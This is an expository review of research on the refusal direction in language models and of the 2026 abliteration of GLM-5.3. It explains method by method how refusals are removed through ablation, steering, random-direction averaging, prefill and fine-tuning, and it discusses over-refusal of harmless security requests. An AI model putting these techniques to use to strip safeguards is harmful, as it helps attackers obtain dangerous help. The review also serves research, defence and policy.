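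Several perpendicular directions could still act through the same mechanism, because later layers mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also became weaker in later layers. They therefore searched for directions whose strength didn't change when they ablated the others. They found several, each less effective than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these directions together stopped more refusals than removing the difference-in-means direction.

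This is good evidence that refusal has more than one component, but weaker evidence for separate mechanisms. The search trained every direction to produce the same target answers, which came from a model with its difference-in-means direction ablated. So the search rewarded new directions for reproducing the effect of ablating the old one. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that using the same targets may have limited how distinct the directions could be.

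In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how safety training changed the activations of Llama 3 8B. They found that one dominant direction governed refusal, and that smaller directions, which tracked features such as role-play and hypothetical stories, strengthened or weakened it. This could help explain why asking a model to play a character sometimes works as a jailbreak.

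*SOM Directions are Better than One* replaces the single average of the harmful activations with several points spread across them. Each point gives its own direction, and with only one point the method becomes difference-in-means. Removing several directions worked better than removing one. However, as Young points out, removing each extra direction takes away some of the model's capacity, and finding several directions doesn't prove that an attacker needs to remove them all.

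### Different kinds of refusal

Chat models also refuse harmless requests, for example when they lack the information, when the question is incomplete, or when the task is something a text model can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, crime, professional advice and incomplete questions.

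They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.6. Typical values in Gemma 2 9B were 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the other directions.

Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect. At high strength, each made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Differences between directions are hard to see when the model refuses nearly everything, but the pattern was similar at lower strengths. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. Some produced short expressions of confusion, and others moral judgements or warnings about the law.

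Ablation showed larger differences. Removing a direction computed from a single set of prompts reversed between 0% and 73.5% of refusals in a mixed test, depending on the set and the model. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets reversed 69.5% in Llama 3 8B, 81.1% in Gemma 2 9B and 87.1% in Qwen 7B. The study argues against a single refusal direction, but it also shows that removing one vector can reverse most refusals if the prompts used to compute it are varied enough.

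Other research from 2026 also indicates that safety refusals are simpler than refusals in general. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* found that the directions that control safety refusals do little to suppress refusals in other contexts. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* separated the directions for refusals due to missing knowledge from those for safety refusals. Adding a knowledge direction made the model cite uncertainty as its reason for refusing, while adding a safety direction made it cite risk.

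Removing part of the refusal direction can make a model deflect harmful requests instead of formally refusing them. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) split the refusal direction in Gemma 2 9B into components. In one test, the model formally refused every harmful request before the researchers ablated one component. Afterward, it formally refused 75% of the requests, deflected 15% without an explicit refusal, and did neither for the remaining 10%. A grader that searched only for "I cannot" could count the deflections as successful attacks.

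Replications have largely supported the original result. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), ablating one direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted the direction from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, both newer than the models first tested, and found that adding and removing it had the expected effects.

### Does the direction represent harm?

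"Refusal direction" was a convenient name, but the researchers warned in their forum post that the direction might instead represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple meaning. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones both in being harmful and in being refused, so subtracting their averages can't separate harm from refusal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's text, the activations grouped requests mostly by whether they were harmful, regardless of whether the model refused. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed tokens that follow the user's text, they grouped requests by whether the model refused. This gave two directions, one for harmfulness and one for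 refusal.

Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another test to tell the two apart. After each harmless request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". The models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it unchanged.

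Zhao and colleagues concluded that the refusal direction produces refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm. Their result for the harmfulness direction is convincing, because simply pushing the model towards refusal would not make it answer "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is less clear, because "No" is also a typical word of refusal, so the direction might have kept the answer at "No" even if the model's judgement had changed. When a reader asked in the comments on the team's LessWrong post about the study what "refusal" meant in this test, the researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by making refusal words more likely, and might not represent the idea of declining to answer.

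Evidence from another model also suggests that the refusal direction is separate from moral judgement. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) ablated the direction in OLMo-3 7B. The model's refusal rate on his test fell from 25% to zero, while its score on moral judgement fell from 75% to 73%. He also copied parts of the model's internal representation of moral content from one request into a matching one. Refusal responded mainly to a narrow signal for harm, while moral judgement drew on much more of the representation. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, refusal responded to broader moral content.

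The origin of the direction is less certain. Arditi and colleagues found that the chat models' direction already separated harmful from harmless instructions in the corresponding base models, before any chat training. That suggests safety training uses an existing signal. Reblitz-Richardson computed a direction from the base version of OLMo-3 and compared it with the final version's. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.155, more than he would expect by chance but far from a match, so he concluded that later training builds most of the refusal signal. Both may be right, because a base model can separate harmful text along many directions, and later training might connect refusal to one that was not very prominent before. But the studies used different models and measures, so they don't settle the question.

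### Models that reason before they answer

All 13 of the original models answered without first writing a chain of thought. In a reasoning model, the chain of thought becomes part of the input for the final answer. Yang, Meier and colleagues (*Beyond a Single Direction*, 2026) tested how this affects refusal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open-weight reasoning model. They chose 100 harmful requests that the model always refused, then steered it by subtracting the refusal direction from its activations.

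| Chain of thought | Steering during the answer | Requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Original text from the refusal | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| New text, written under steering | Yes | 94% |
| The same new text, reused | No | 48% |

Steering worked much less well than in ordinary chat models when the original chain of thought was left in place. That chain of thought already contained reasons to refuse, and the model continued from them. When the model could write new reasoning under steering, it complied almost every time. Nearly half of the effect remained when the researchers stopped steering but kept the new reasoning.

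Yang and colleagues see this as a sign that reasoning makes models more resistant to changes in their activations alone. That is true only if something keeps the original reasoning fixed. An attacker who controls the model has no reason to keep it fixed and can steer the model from the first word of its reasoning, so the relevant figure for that attacker is 94%. The single direction doesn't fully explain refusal in this model, though, because the written reasoning also affects whether the model refuses. The study covers only one model, which its developers made by training Llama to imitate a larger reasoning model, so the result may not apply to others.

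GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, is a clearer exception. Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction that could be used to remove its refusals while keeping its answers coherent. Ablation reversed only 4% of refusals on new requests. The model's chain of thought could also lead it into or out of a refusal. Such a direction may still exist, but the standard method does not work on every model.

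### What survives of the original claim

The evidence supports the practical claim better than the explanation for it. In most of the chat models that researchers have tested, removing one well-chosen vector stops most refusals of harmful requests, usually with little damage to general ability. Some kinds of refusal remain, and removing other vectors can also work. The vector probably doesn't represent harm. Models seem to detect harm elsewhere and pass the result to the answer through a narrow channel, which the edit blocks.

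The forum post warned that the finding might not hold for larger models or those with different safety training. That warning was justified for GPT-OSS-20B. But resistance has not steadily increased, since Young found that newer models were harder to edit in some families and not in others.

The dispute matters more to defenders than to attackers, because an attacker needs only one direction that works, while a developer who protects a single direction may leave others open to attack. Developers who want robust refusals might do better to connect them more closely to the model's detection of harm, which is the aim of the training method *HARC* (2026).

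### Fine-tuning had already removed refusals

Before anyone had found the refusal direction, people could already remove a model's refusals without knowing how refusal worked inside it. They trained the model a little further (fine-tuned it) on examples of harmful requests followed by helpful answers. By 2023, several teams had shown that this cheaply undid months of safety work. Lermen and co-authors, for instance, did it to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

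Arditi and colleagues compared the two methods, using LoRA for fine-tuning. LoRA is a common technique that trains a small set of additional numbers instead of all the weights.

| | Removing the direction | Fine-tuning with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful material needed | 128 requests to find the direction and 32 to select it, without answers | 243 requests, each with a harmful answer |
| Computation | Running the model and editing its weights, without training | About 10 minutes of training on one A100, a data-centre processor |
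| What the attacker obtains | One vector, which also works for steering and for designing prompts | A changed model |

They estimated that removing the direction from a 70-billion-parameter model would cost less than $5. That is much less than $200, but few people who want an uncensored model would find $200 prohibitive, and fine-tuning can cost far less than that. Ten minutes on an A100 rented at $3 an hour costs 50 cents.

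Neither method was clearly more effective. Both removed nearly all refusals and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Fine-tuning also seems to leave the model's detection of harm in place. Zhao and colleagues found that the internal signal for harmfulness had hardly changed in models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. So fine-tuning may work in much the same way as removing the refusal direction, by disconnecting refusal from a signal that remains in the model.

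The difference in data probably matters more than the difference in cost. Someone who fine-tunes a model has to write a few hundred harmful answers or get them from another model, and the choice of answers influences what the model learns. An attacker who removes the direction needs only a list of requests, and researchers have published such lists for safety tests. The attacker also has no training run to set up or monitor. This makes the method easier to automate and easier for people with less experience to use.

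In their forum post, the researchers argued that publishing the method introduced no new risk, because fine-tuning could already achieve the same result and the developers of all the models they studied had also released base versions without safety training. This argument is largely convincing for people able to fine-tune a model, but less so for those who could not or would not have done so, because a simpler method can increase the number of attackers even if it does not make any one of them more capable.

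Attackers could already remove refusals from open-weight models by fine-tuning them, and the refusal direction made this more convenient. It helped more against closed models, whose weights outsiders cannot edit. Unlike a fine-tuned copy of Llama 3, the refusal direction shows an attacker which internal signal a jailbreak should suppress. Huang and colleagues used it to find suffixes on Llama 3 that also worked on OpenAI's closed models.

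## How refusal removal went from a paper to a commercial service

The forum post on the refusal direction appeared in late April 2024, and Arditi and colleagues' paper followed in June. In May, a hobbyist published an edited chat model and called it "abliterated", a blend of "ablated" and "obliterated", to distinguish it from the "uncensored" models that people were already making by fine-tuning. By mid-June, someone had posted a step-by-step tutorial on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models.

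With the early recipes, users relied on their own judgement to pick a layer, read some of the edited model's answers, and try again if it still refused or had stopped making sense. By late 2025, automated tools could do this by trying many versions of the edit and scoring each one on how many harmful requests the model still refused and how far its answers to harmless requests had drifted from the original model's. Arditi and colleagues used similar criteria to choose their direction, but people can now run these tools without knowing what a direction is.

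In October 2025, Bahrad Sokhansanj's survey *Uncensored AI in the Wild* drew on 8,608 online repositories of open-weight models altered to weaken their safety training. In its tests, 20 of the altered models complied with an average of 80.0% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models. The repository count overstates the number of distinct models because people often upload the same one in several compressed sizes. It also includes fine-tuned models as well as abliterated ones, so it indicates demand for models that don't refuse but provides little evidence of which method people prefer.

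### Three days from release to resale

On August 14, 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, announced a model called GLM-5.3 but held back its weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find software vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, and wanted time to test and strengthen its safety controls. During those two weeks, only selected security partners could use the model. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

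The weights appeared on Hugging Face on August 28, according to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026). The blogger Jeroen Vonk notes in *Open weights, no brakes* (2026) that modified versions were online within days. One of the first came from a company.

Abliteration, a start-up founded in Palo Alto in 2025, launched its version on August 31. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that the company used "orthogonalization", a more technical name for abliteration. The company says the edit affects only refusals, so the model reasons and codes as well as the original. It also says its models will not produce text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. Removing refusals in general would also remove them for those two subjects, so these limits probably depend on a filter or extra training.

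Some people have reason to pay for an edit that hobbyists give away, because GLM-5.3 is too large for an ordinary computer. Its weights fill 141 files and need data-centre hardware, according to Vonk, and Cornelißen puts the minimum at 217 GB. Many people who want an edited copy could not run one, so a company can make the edit and run the model for them.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe had predicted something similar in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, after Z.ai released the previous model in June 2026. He expected a "dark economy" of people serving powerful open-weight models to attackers, like the existing markets in malware and stolen passwords. Abliteration does not fit that description very well, since it advertises openly and gives quotes to journalists.

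### What Anthropic measured

On September 29 Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried to get the model to carry out a harmful task in a simulated world, making 50 attempts with each of three methods. The results below come from Vonk's summary.

| Method | What the attacker does | How often GLM-5.3 complied |
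|---|---|---|
| Cover story | Tells the model that it is taking part in a security exercise | 64% |
| Prefill | Writes the start of the model's reasoning, as if it had already decided to go ahead | 92% |
| Abliteration | Edits the weights to remove refusals | 100% |

Only the third method comes from interpretability. It beat the second by four trials out of 50, a difference small enough to be chance. A run of 50 successes is also compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 6%. On this task, an attacker who had the weights but knew nothing about refusal directions would have done almost as well by writing the first few lines of the model's reasoning.

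*AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reports refusal scores on three public sets of dangerous requests, which give a better idea of what the edit does in general.

| Benchmark | Original GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's abliterated version |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | About 90% | 3% |
| HarmBench | About 90% | 2% |
| StrongREJECT | About 90% | 12% |

Fasano and colleagues found no significant loss of capability, and the edited model answered science questions as well as before. This agrees with Arditi and colleagues' 2024 findings in much smaller models. It also shows that the method still works on at least one large model that reasons before it answers, which the failure on GPT-OSS-20B had left uncertain.

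Anthropic's report includes a sample of the edited model's reasoning about a user who wants help killing people. The model goes through ethical objections, puts them aside and helps. This is only one example, chosen by the people who made the model, but it fits the earlier evidence that the edit leaves a model's detection of harm intact.

Vonk puts the cost of the edit at roughly $4,400, for about 2,200 hours of processor time, compared with the $5 that Arditi and colleagues had estimated for a model with 70 billion parameters. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. If so, more than two-thirds of the time went on learning how to do the edit for this model. A small criminal group could afford even $4,400, and if it shared the result, other groups would not have to pay.

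### How capable is the model without its refusals?

How dangerous an edited model is depends on the abilities it had before the edit. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had announced in April 2026 and given only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known bugs in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second test with 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%.

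The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, had published its own assessment on September 17. Fasano and colleagues quote its judgement that GLM-5.3 is the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Vonk points out that CAISI also put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best US models, a finding that suits Anthropic less well. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% and the best US model scored 100%. On ExploitGym, a related test, the scores were 9.4% and 44.4%.

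These results look contradictory, partly because CAISI and Anthropic scored models differently. CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit. In its version of ExploitBench, a model earns up to 16 "flags" for each bug as its attack becomes more powerful. Anthropic counted only complete attacks, so a model that earned eight flags on every bug would score 50% with CAISI and zero with Anthropic.

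Anthropic also compared against a model from April, while CAISI compared against the best US result available in September. A model that nearly equals one from five months earlier is roughly four months behind, so the two assessments agree more than you would expect from the arguments about them.

Both tested the US models with their safeguards switched off, which the public cannot do. For someone without special access, the more relevant comparison is between an edited GLM-5.3 and a closed model with its filters on. The edited model would clearly be more useful for overtly harmful requests. Fasano and colleagues report that the simple attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude with its safeguards on.

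### Tasks that the original model never refused

Anthropic's benchmarks consist mostly of openly harmful requests. Much of hacking does not look openly harmful, because security testers also find weaknesses and build attacks to demonstrate them.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI wrote 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when testers added a published jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI then gave it, which required it to build attacks step by step and had no malicious framing.

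The newer model, GLM-5.3, behaved the same way. The security company Irregular tested the official, unedited version on 13 scenarios that required multi-stage attacks on simulated networks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The model refused none of them and completed three at least once. Abliteration would not have helped in those scenarios because there were no refusals to remove.

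So the fall from 90% to a few per cent probably exaggerates how much the edit helps a competent hacker. The edit would help more with requests that can't be made without revealing their purpose, which may include those about biology. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models that CAISI tested, though more often than US ones, and published jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. An edited model avoids that loss of detail because the user can ask the question plainly.

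CAISI did not test an abliterated version of GLM-5.2, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound. These results measure how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts alone, and anyone with the weights can always do at least that well.

### The argument over selling it

Abliteration advertises its model for offensive security work, "red teaming" (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) and testing AI agents. Wright reports that many customers had complained that Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, refused harmless requests that touched on cybersecurity or biology. Testers can't check whether an attack works if their assistant won't write it, and criminals will not have the same difficulty.

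There is at least one real case of this problem. Axios reports that Hugging Face suffered a breach involving OpenAI's models in 2026 and turned to GLM-5.2 because the leading US models refused to help investigate it. This is good evidence that over-cautious refusals can hurt defenders, but weaker evidence for Abliteration's product, because the ordinary GLM-5.2 apparently did not refuse.

Critics object mainly to the lack of any check on who does the work. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called it alarming that US companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. The investor and podcast host Ejaaz Amahadeen predicted a grey market in jailbroken copies of the same models. Wright himself says that removing safeguards altogether is a reckless response to excessive refusals.

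As a middle course, a developer can give a less restricted model only to people it has vetted. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues say the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai did something similar during its two-week delay. But vetting leaves out defenders the developer doesn't know or doesn't choose. Saxe complained that the restrictions on Mythos had kept the best tool from defenders just as attackers were getting open-weight agents that were nearly as good. Abliteration's customers presumably include some of the defenders who were left out.

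### Who gains from the warnings?

The dispute over GLM-5.3 is also part of an older one about whether developers should publish weights. In July 2026, after reports that the US government might ban domestic use of Chinese open models, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang published an open letter defending open weights. Wright reports that Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed it, while Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Huang argued that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying the prices of the leading closed ones. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026), thinks the clearest argument for open weights is that openness prevents a few companies from concentrating power.

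Huang's third argument, unlike the first two, depends on whether refusals can survive editing. He claimed that open models are easier to safeguard because a large community can inspect them and find their flaws. This works for ordinary software, where users want the repaired version and install it. It works less well for refusals. A developer can release a model with better refusals, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, and those who removed the refusals on purpose don't want the new version.

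Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. Vonk notes that the company doesn't release its own weights, that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and that the report ends by asking governments to test the model's successors. Huang also has a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the processors people need to run open models.

Anthropic's interest is a better reason to doubt what it emphasizes than what it measured. Anyone with enough hardware can download GLM-5.3 and check the refusal scores, and Abliteration, whose interests are almost the opposite, makes the same basic claim in its advertising. Anthropic's wording is more open to argument. Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards", and Vonk points out that they don't mention the two-week delay that Z.ai said it had used to strengthen them. Z.ai may well have done that work, but training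 the model to refuse more firmly would not have protected it from an edit that removes refusals.

### Has anyone been harmed?

The tests measure whether the model refuses and what it can do in a laboratory. Harm can only be inferred from these results, because it also requires an attacker who wants to use such a model, gains something from it that was not already available, and successfully attacks a real target. In its report, Anthropic predicts that states and other groups will probably use models like GLM-5.3 to cause harm.

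Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argued in early October that the forecast was not coming true. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. Blanco (2026) likewise reported in *GLM-5.3* that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by October 6. Lambert also argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He saw this as a test of predictions like that of the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals would be "an actual disaster".

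Widely used software then had a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures, which some people called "Black October", and a very large theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on October 30, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his claim but admitted to being nervous. He thought "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period in which companies would have to change how they work with software. He also gave a reason why harm might lag behind capability. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it with the Firefox browser, but a criminal would still have to put the page online and get victims to visit it.

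None of this settles how much harm the model has done. A rise in disclosed vulnerabilities does not show which models found them, and many of the people looking were defenders. The lack of attributed attacks is also weak evidence that the model has done little harm, because someone who runs a model privately leaves no record with a provider. Anthropic could report in September that people had tried to use Claude to develop biological weapons because it monitors what its customers ask, but nobody is in a position to report the same about downloaded copies of GLM-5.3.

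In August, Axios mentioned that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The attack took place before the GLM-5.3 weights were public, and Axios doesn't mention removed refusals. The argument that abliterated models in particular cause harm is still based mostly on what they could do.

### Would the trade exist without interpretability?

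Even if nobody had found the refusal direction, a company could probably still have sold a GLM-5.3 retrained not to refuse, though in a less convenient form. In 2023 hobbyists were already making uncensored models by deleting the refusals from a set of example conversations and training a base model on the rest.

Interpretability mainly made refusal removal more convenient. The edit saves a seller from collecting training examples, and it keeps the model close to the original, which is Abliteration's main selling point. The simpler method may also partly explain the speed, although three days would have been enough for a modest fine-tuning run, and the company could have prepared using the earlier GLM-5.2.

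Nobody seems to have removed one large recent model's refusals both ways, with equal effort, and compared the results on difficult harmful tasks, so the evidence does not allow a more exact answer. For now, it is reasonable to think that the refusal direction made this trade easier to enter and its products somewhat better, but that demand and the availability of the weights did more to create it.

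### Which rules apply

The United States has very few rules that restrict removing refusals from AI models. In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a framework under which the largest developers voluntarily submit new models for a government safety check before release. Wright reports that the framework exempts all open-source models, and that no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards. On September 29, the day Anthropic's report came out, technology executives at a White House summit agreed to police themselves, signing a document that President Trump reportedly described as "morally binding". That agreement does not bind an anonymous person who uploads an edited model. Using any model to break into a computer without permission is still a crime, but that law applies to the user, and only after the fact.

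The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering this kind of editing, but it also mostly fails to. It gives providers of the most capable general-purpose models, open or closed, duties such as assessing and reducing serious risks. But under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Anthropic's edit took 2,200 hours of processor time, while training a model of this size usually takes millions.

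That threshold makes sense for ordinary fine-tuning, where it spares small companies from duties designed for large laboratories. But it rests on the assumption that changes requiring little computing power are minor. Abliteration requires little and removes most of a model's refusals. Removing a behaviour will take even less computing power as interpretability tools get better at locating it.

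## Steering vectors, learned features and safety neurons used against safety training

Abliteration removes one particular direction, which somebody has to find first. An attacker who can change a model's activations while it runs has other options. Steering adds a direction v to the activations x,

x′ = x + αv

where α sets the strength. The direction can stand for almost any concept, from jailbreaking to the Portuguese language, or for nothing at all. All of these can weaken refusals, and a developer who only wants to change a model's style or output format can do so by accident.

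### Finding a direction and a strength

Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad*, tested how easily steering could jailbreak eight open-weight models. They compared two methods of finding a direction for the concept of jailbreaking, both of which start with pairs of contrasting prompts:

- Representation engineering subtracts the activations within each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. It then steers only the layers that most influence the concept.
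- Universal steering trains a predictor at each layer to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and takes the direction that affects its predictions the most. It steers every layer.

The attacker also has to choose a strength high enough that the model stops refusing but not so high that it produces gibberish. Agarwal and colleagues first looked for the highest strength at which a model mostly refused and the lowest at which it mostly produced gibberish. They then tried evenly spaced strengths between the two and kept the one that produced the most compliant answers.

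The search used ten harmful requests. The table shows how often the models then complied with 100 others.

| Model | Universal steering | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (compressed) | 91% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57% | 82% |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 0% |

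The result for GPT-OSS-20B is surprising because Reblitz-Richardson had reversed only 4% of its refusals by ablating a direction. The studies used different requests and graders, but the interventions also differ. Ablation only removes the activations' existing component along a direction, while steering can add as much of that direction as the attacker chooses. A model that resists abliteration may therefore still be vulnerable to steering.

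These percentages probably overstate how useful the answers were. Another AI model, Grok-4, wrote the requests and judged the responses, after GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had refused to judge them. Grok-4 classified each response as refusal, gibberish, redirection to a harmless topic, or compliance, but did not rate its quality. For example, it counted as compliance a response that advised a would-be counterfeiter to use a fake bill, replace the real money, and use a fake bill.

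### Why GPT-OSS-120B resisted

Agarwal and colleagues did not test any explanation for the failure on GPT-OSS-120B. Size alone can't explain it, since both methods jailbroke the larger Llama and Qwen models more easily than the smaller ones. The general design can't fully explain it either, because both GPT-OSS models reason before they answer and are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, or experts. The larger model has 128 experts and the smaller one 32, so refusal might depend on more components in the larger one, but this is speculation. OpenAI may also have trained the two models differently.

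Both methods may also have failed to find a good direction in GPT-OSS-120B. Representation engineering failed completely on Phi-4 14B, but universal steering then succeeded on 55% of the requests. Without that second result, Phi-4 14B would have looked just as robust as GPT-OSS-120B, so a third method might succeed on GPT-OSS-120B too.

The search was also small. The 0% for GPT-OSS-120B means the search found no usable strength, so there was no steered version to try on the 100 test requests. A strength that worked on one request in ten would still have had a 35% chance of producing no successes in ten requests. The result is good evidence that this model is harder to steer than the others, but weak evidence that it can't be steered.

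### Random directions

Steering a model even in a random direction can weaken its refusals. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 harmful requests that they always refused without steering. Random steering raised the rate of harmful answers from zero to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request.

High steering strengths can damage a model's other abilities, so for their main test they chose strengths that barely changed its score on MMLU, an academic benchmark. They tried 1,000 random directions on each model. Across all directions and requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B did so 3.8% of the time.

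They also steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into labelled concepts. Steering with these features also produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time. In a separate test on a single request, using the same layer and strength for both, the features produced harmful answers more often than random directions, by 1 to 4 percentage points.

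Some of the most effective features had harmless labels. One stood for "brand identity" and another for verbs such as "may" and "might". A feature for Portuguese made the model answer in Portuguese, as intended, but also made it comply with a harmful request it normally refused.

Of the 1,000 features, 817 worked on at least one request. This count adds little to the 4.6% average, because if every feature had an independent 4.6% chance on each of 100 requests, about 99% would work at least once. It matters more to defenders that success on one request was a poor predictor of success on others. The most effective feature worked on only 35 requests, and features that worked on one category of harm often failed on the rest, so defenders cannot draw up a short list of dangerous features and ban them.

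The judge in this study, a small Qwen model, counted incoherent answers as safe. When people checked its verdicts, 94% of the answers it had marked as harmful really were. At that precision, the true average share of harmful answers would be about 4.3% instead of 4.6%, unless the judge also missed some harmful answers.

An attacker can make random steering much more effective. Korznikov and colleagues averaged 20 random directions that had each worked on the same request, then tested the average on the other 99 requests. On Falcon3 7B, the rate of harmful answers rose from 5.7% with ordinary random directions to 63.4%. On Llama 3.1 70B, it reached 50.4%, about twice the rate for random directions. The method raised the rate about fourfold on average, though it did poorly on Qwen2.5 32B.

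Averaging probably helps because it keeps what the successful directions have in common. For example, the average of (1, 3), (1, −2) and (1, −1) is (1, 0), because the shared first number stays the same and the differences in the second cancel out. The attacker only needs a way to steer the model and read its answers, not access to its weights or gradients.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

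Developers usually steer with directions made for a purpose, and these can have larger effects than random ones. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, made steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They made each vector by comparing a model's activations when it chose an answer that showed the trait with its activations when it chose one that did not. They then sent harmful requests to six steered models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families.

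Steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points on plain requests. With simple jailbreak templates, such as an instruction not to apologise, it raised the rate by as much as 57 points and lowered it by as much as 50. Sycophancy vectors generally made models easier to jailbreak, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them harder.

The names of the traits therefore don't predict the effect very well, but a vector's overlap with the refusal direction does. Suppose the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8) and a developer steers with (1, −2). The overlap is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1, so each unit of steering also lowers the refusal signal by 1. In five of the six models, a vector's similarity to the refusal direction had a correlation of −0.92 to −0.95 with its effect on attack success. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, showed no clear relationship.

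Li and colleagues also tested the explanation by removing the overlapping part from the steering vectors, using the same subtraction that ablation applies to activations. In the example, (1, −2) becomes (1.6, −1.2), which does not change the refusal signal. The corrected vectors consistently had less effect on attack success. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because it shows that the overlap causes at least part of the problem.

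Korznikov and colleagues looked for the same overlap in their harmful features and found almost none. Both results may be right. A vector built from a model's answers to questions about sycophancy may easily pick up something related to agreeing or refusing, whereas a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any other. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that their directions disturb the middle layers, where the model is still computing whether to refuse. Random steering had much less effect in later layers, which is some indirect evidence for this, but they did not identify what the steering disrupts.

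*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* describes an optimisation method for reducing the damage, which finds and removes the part of a vector that harms safety and contributes little to the vector's purpose. The method should work best where the harmful part is easy to separate. *The Rogue Scalpel* suggests that removing overlap with the refusal direction would not be enough to fix a feature like "brand identity".

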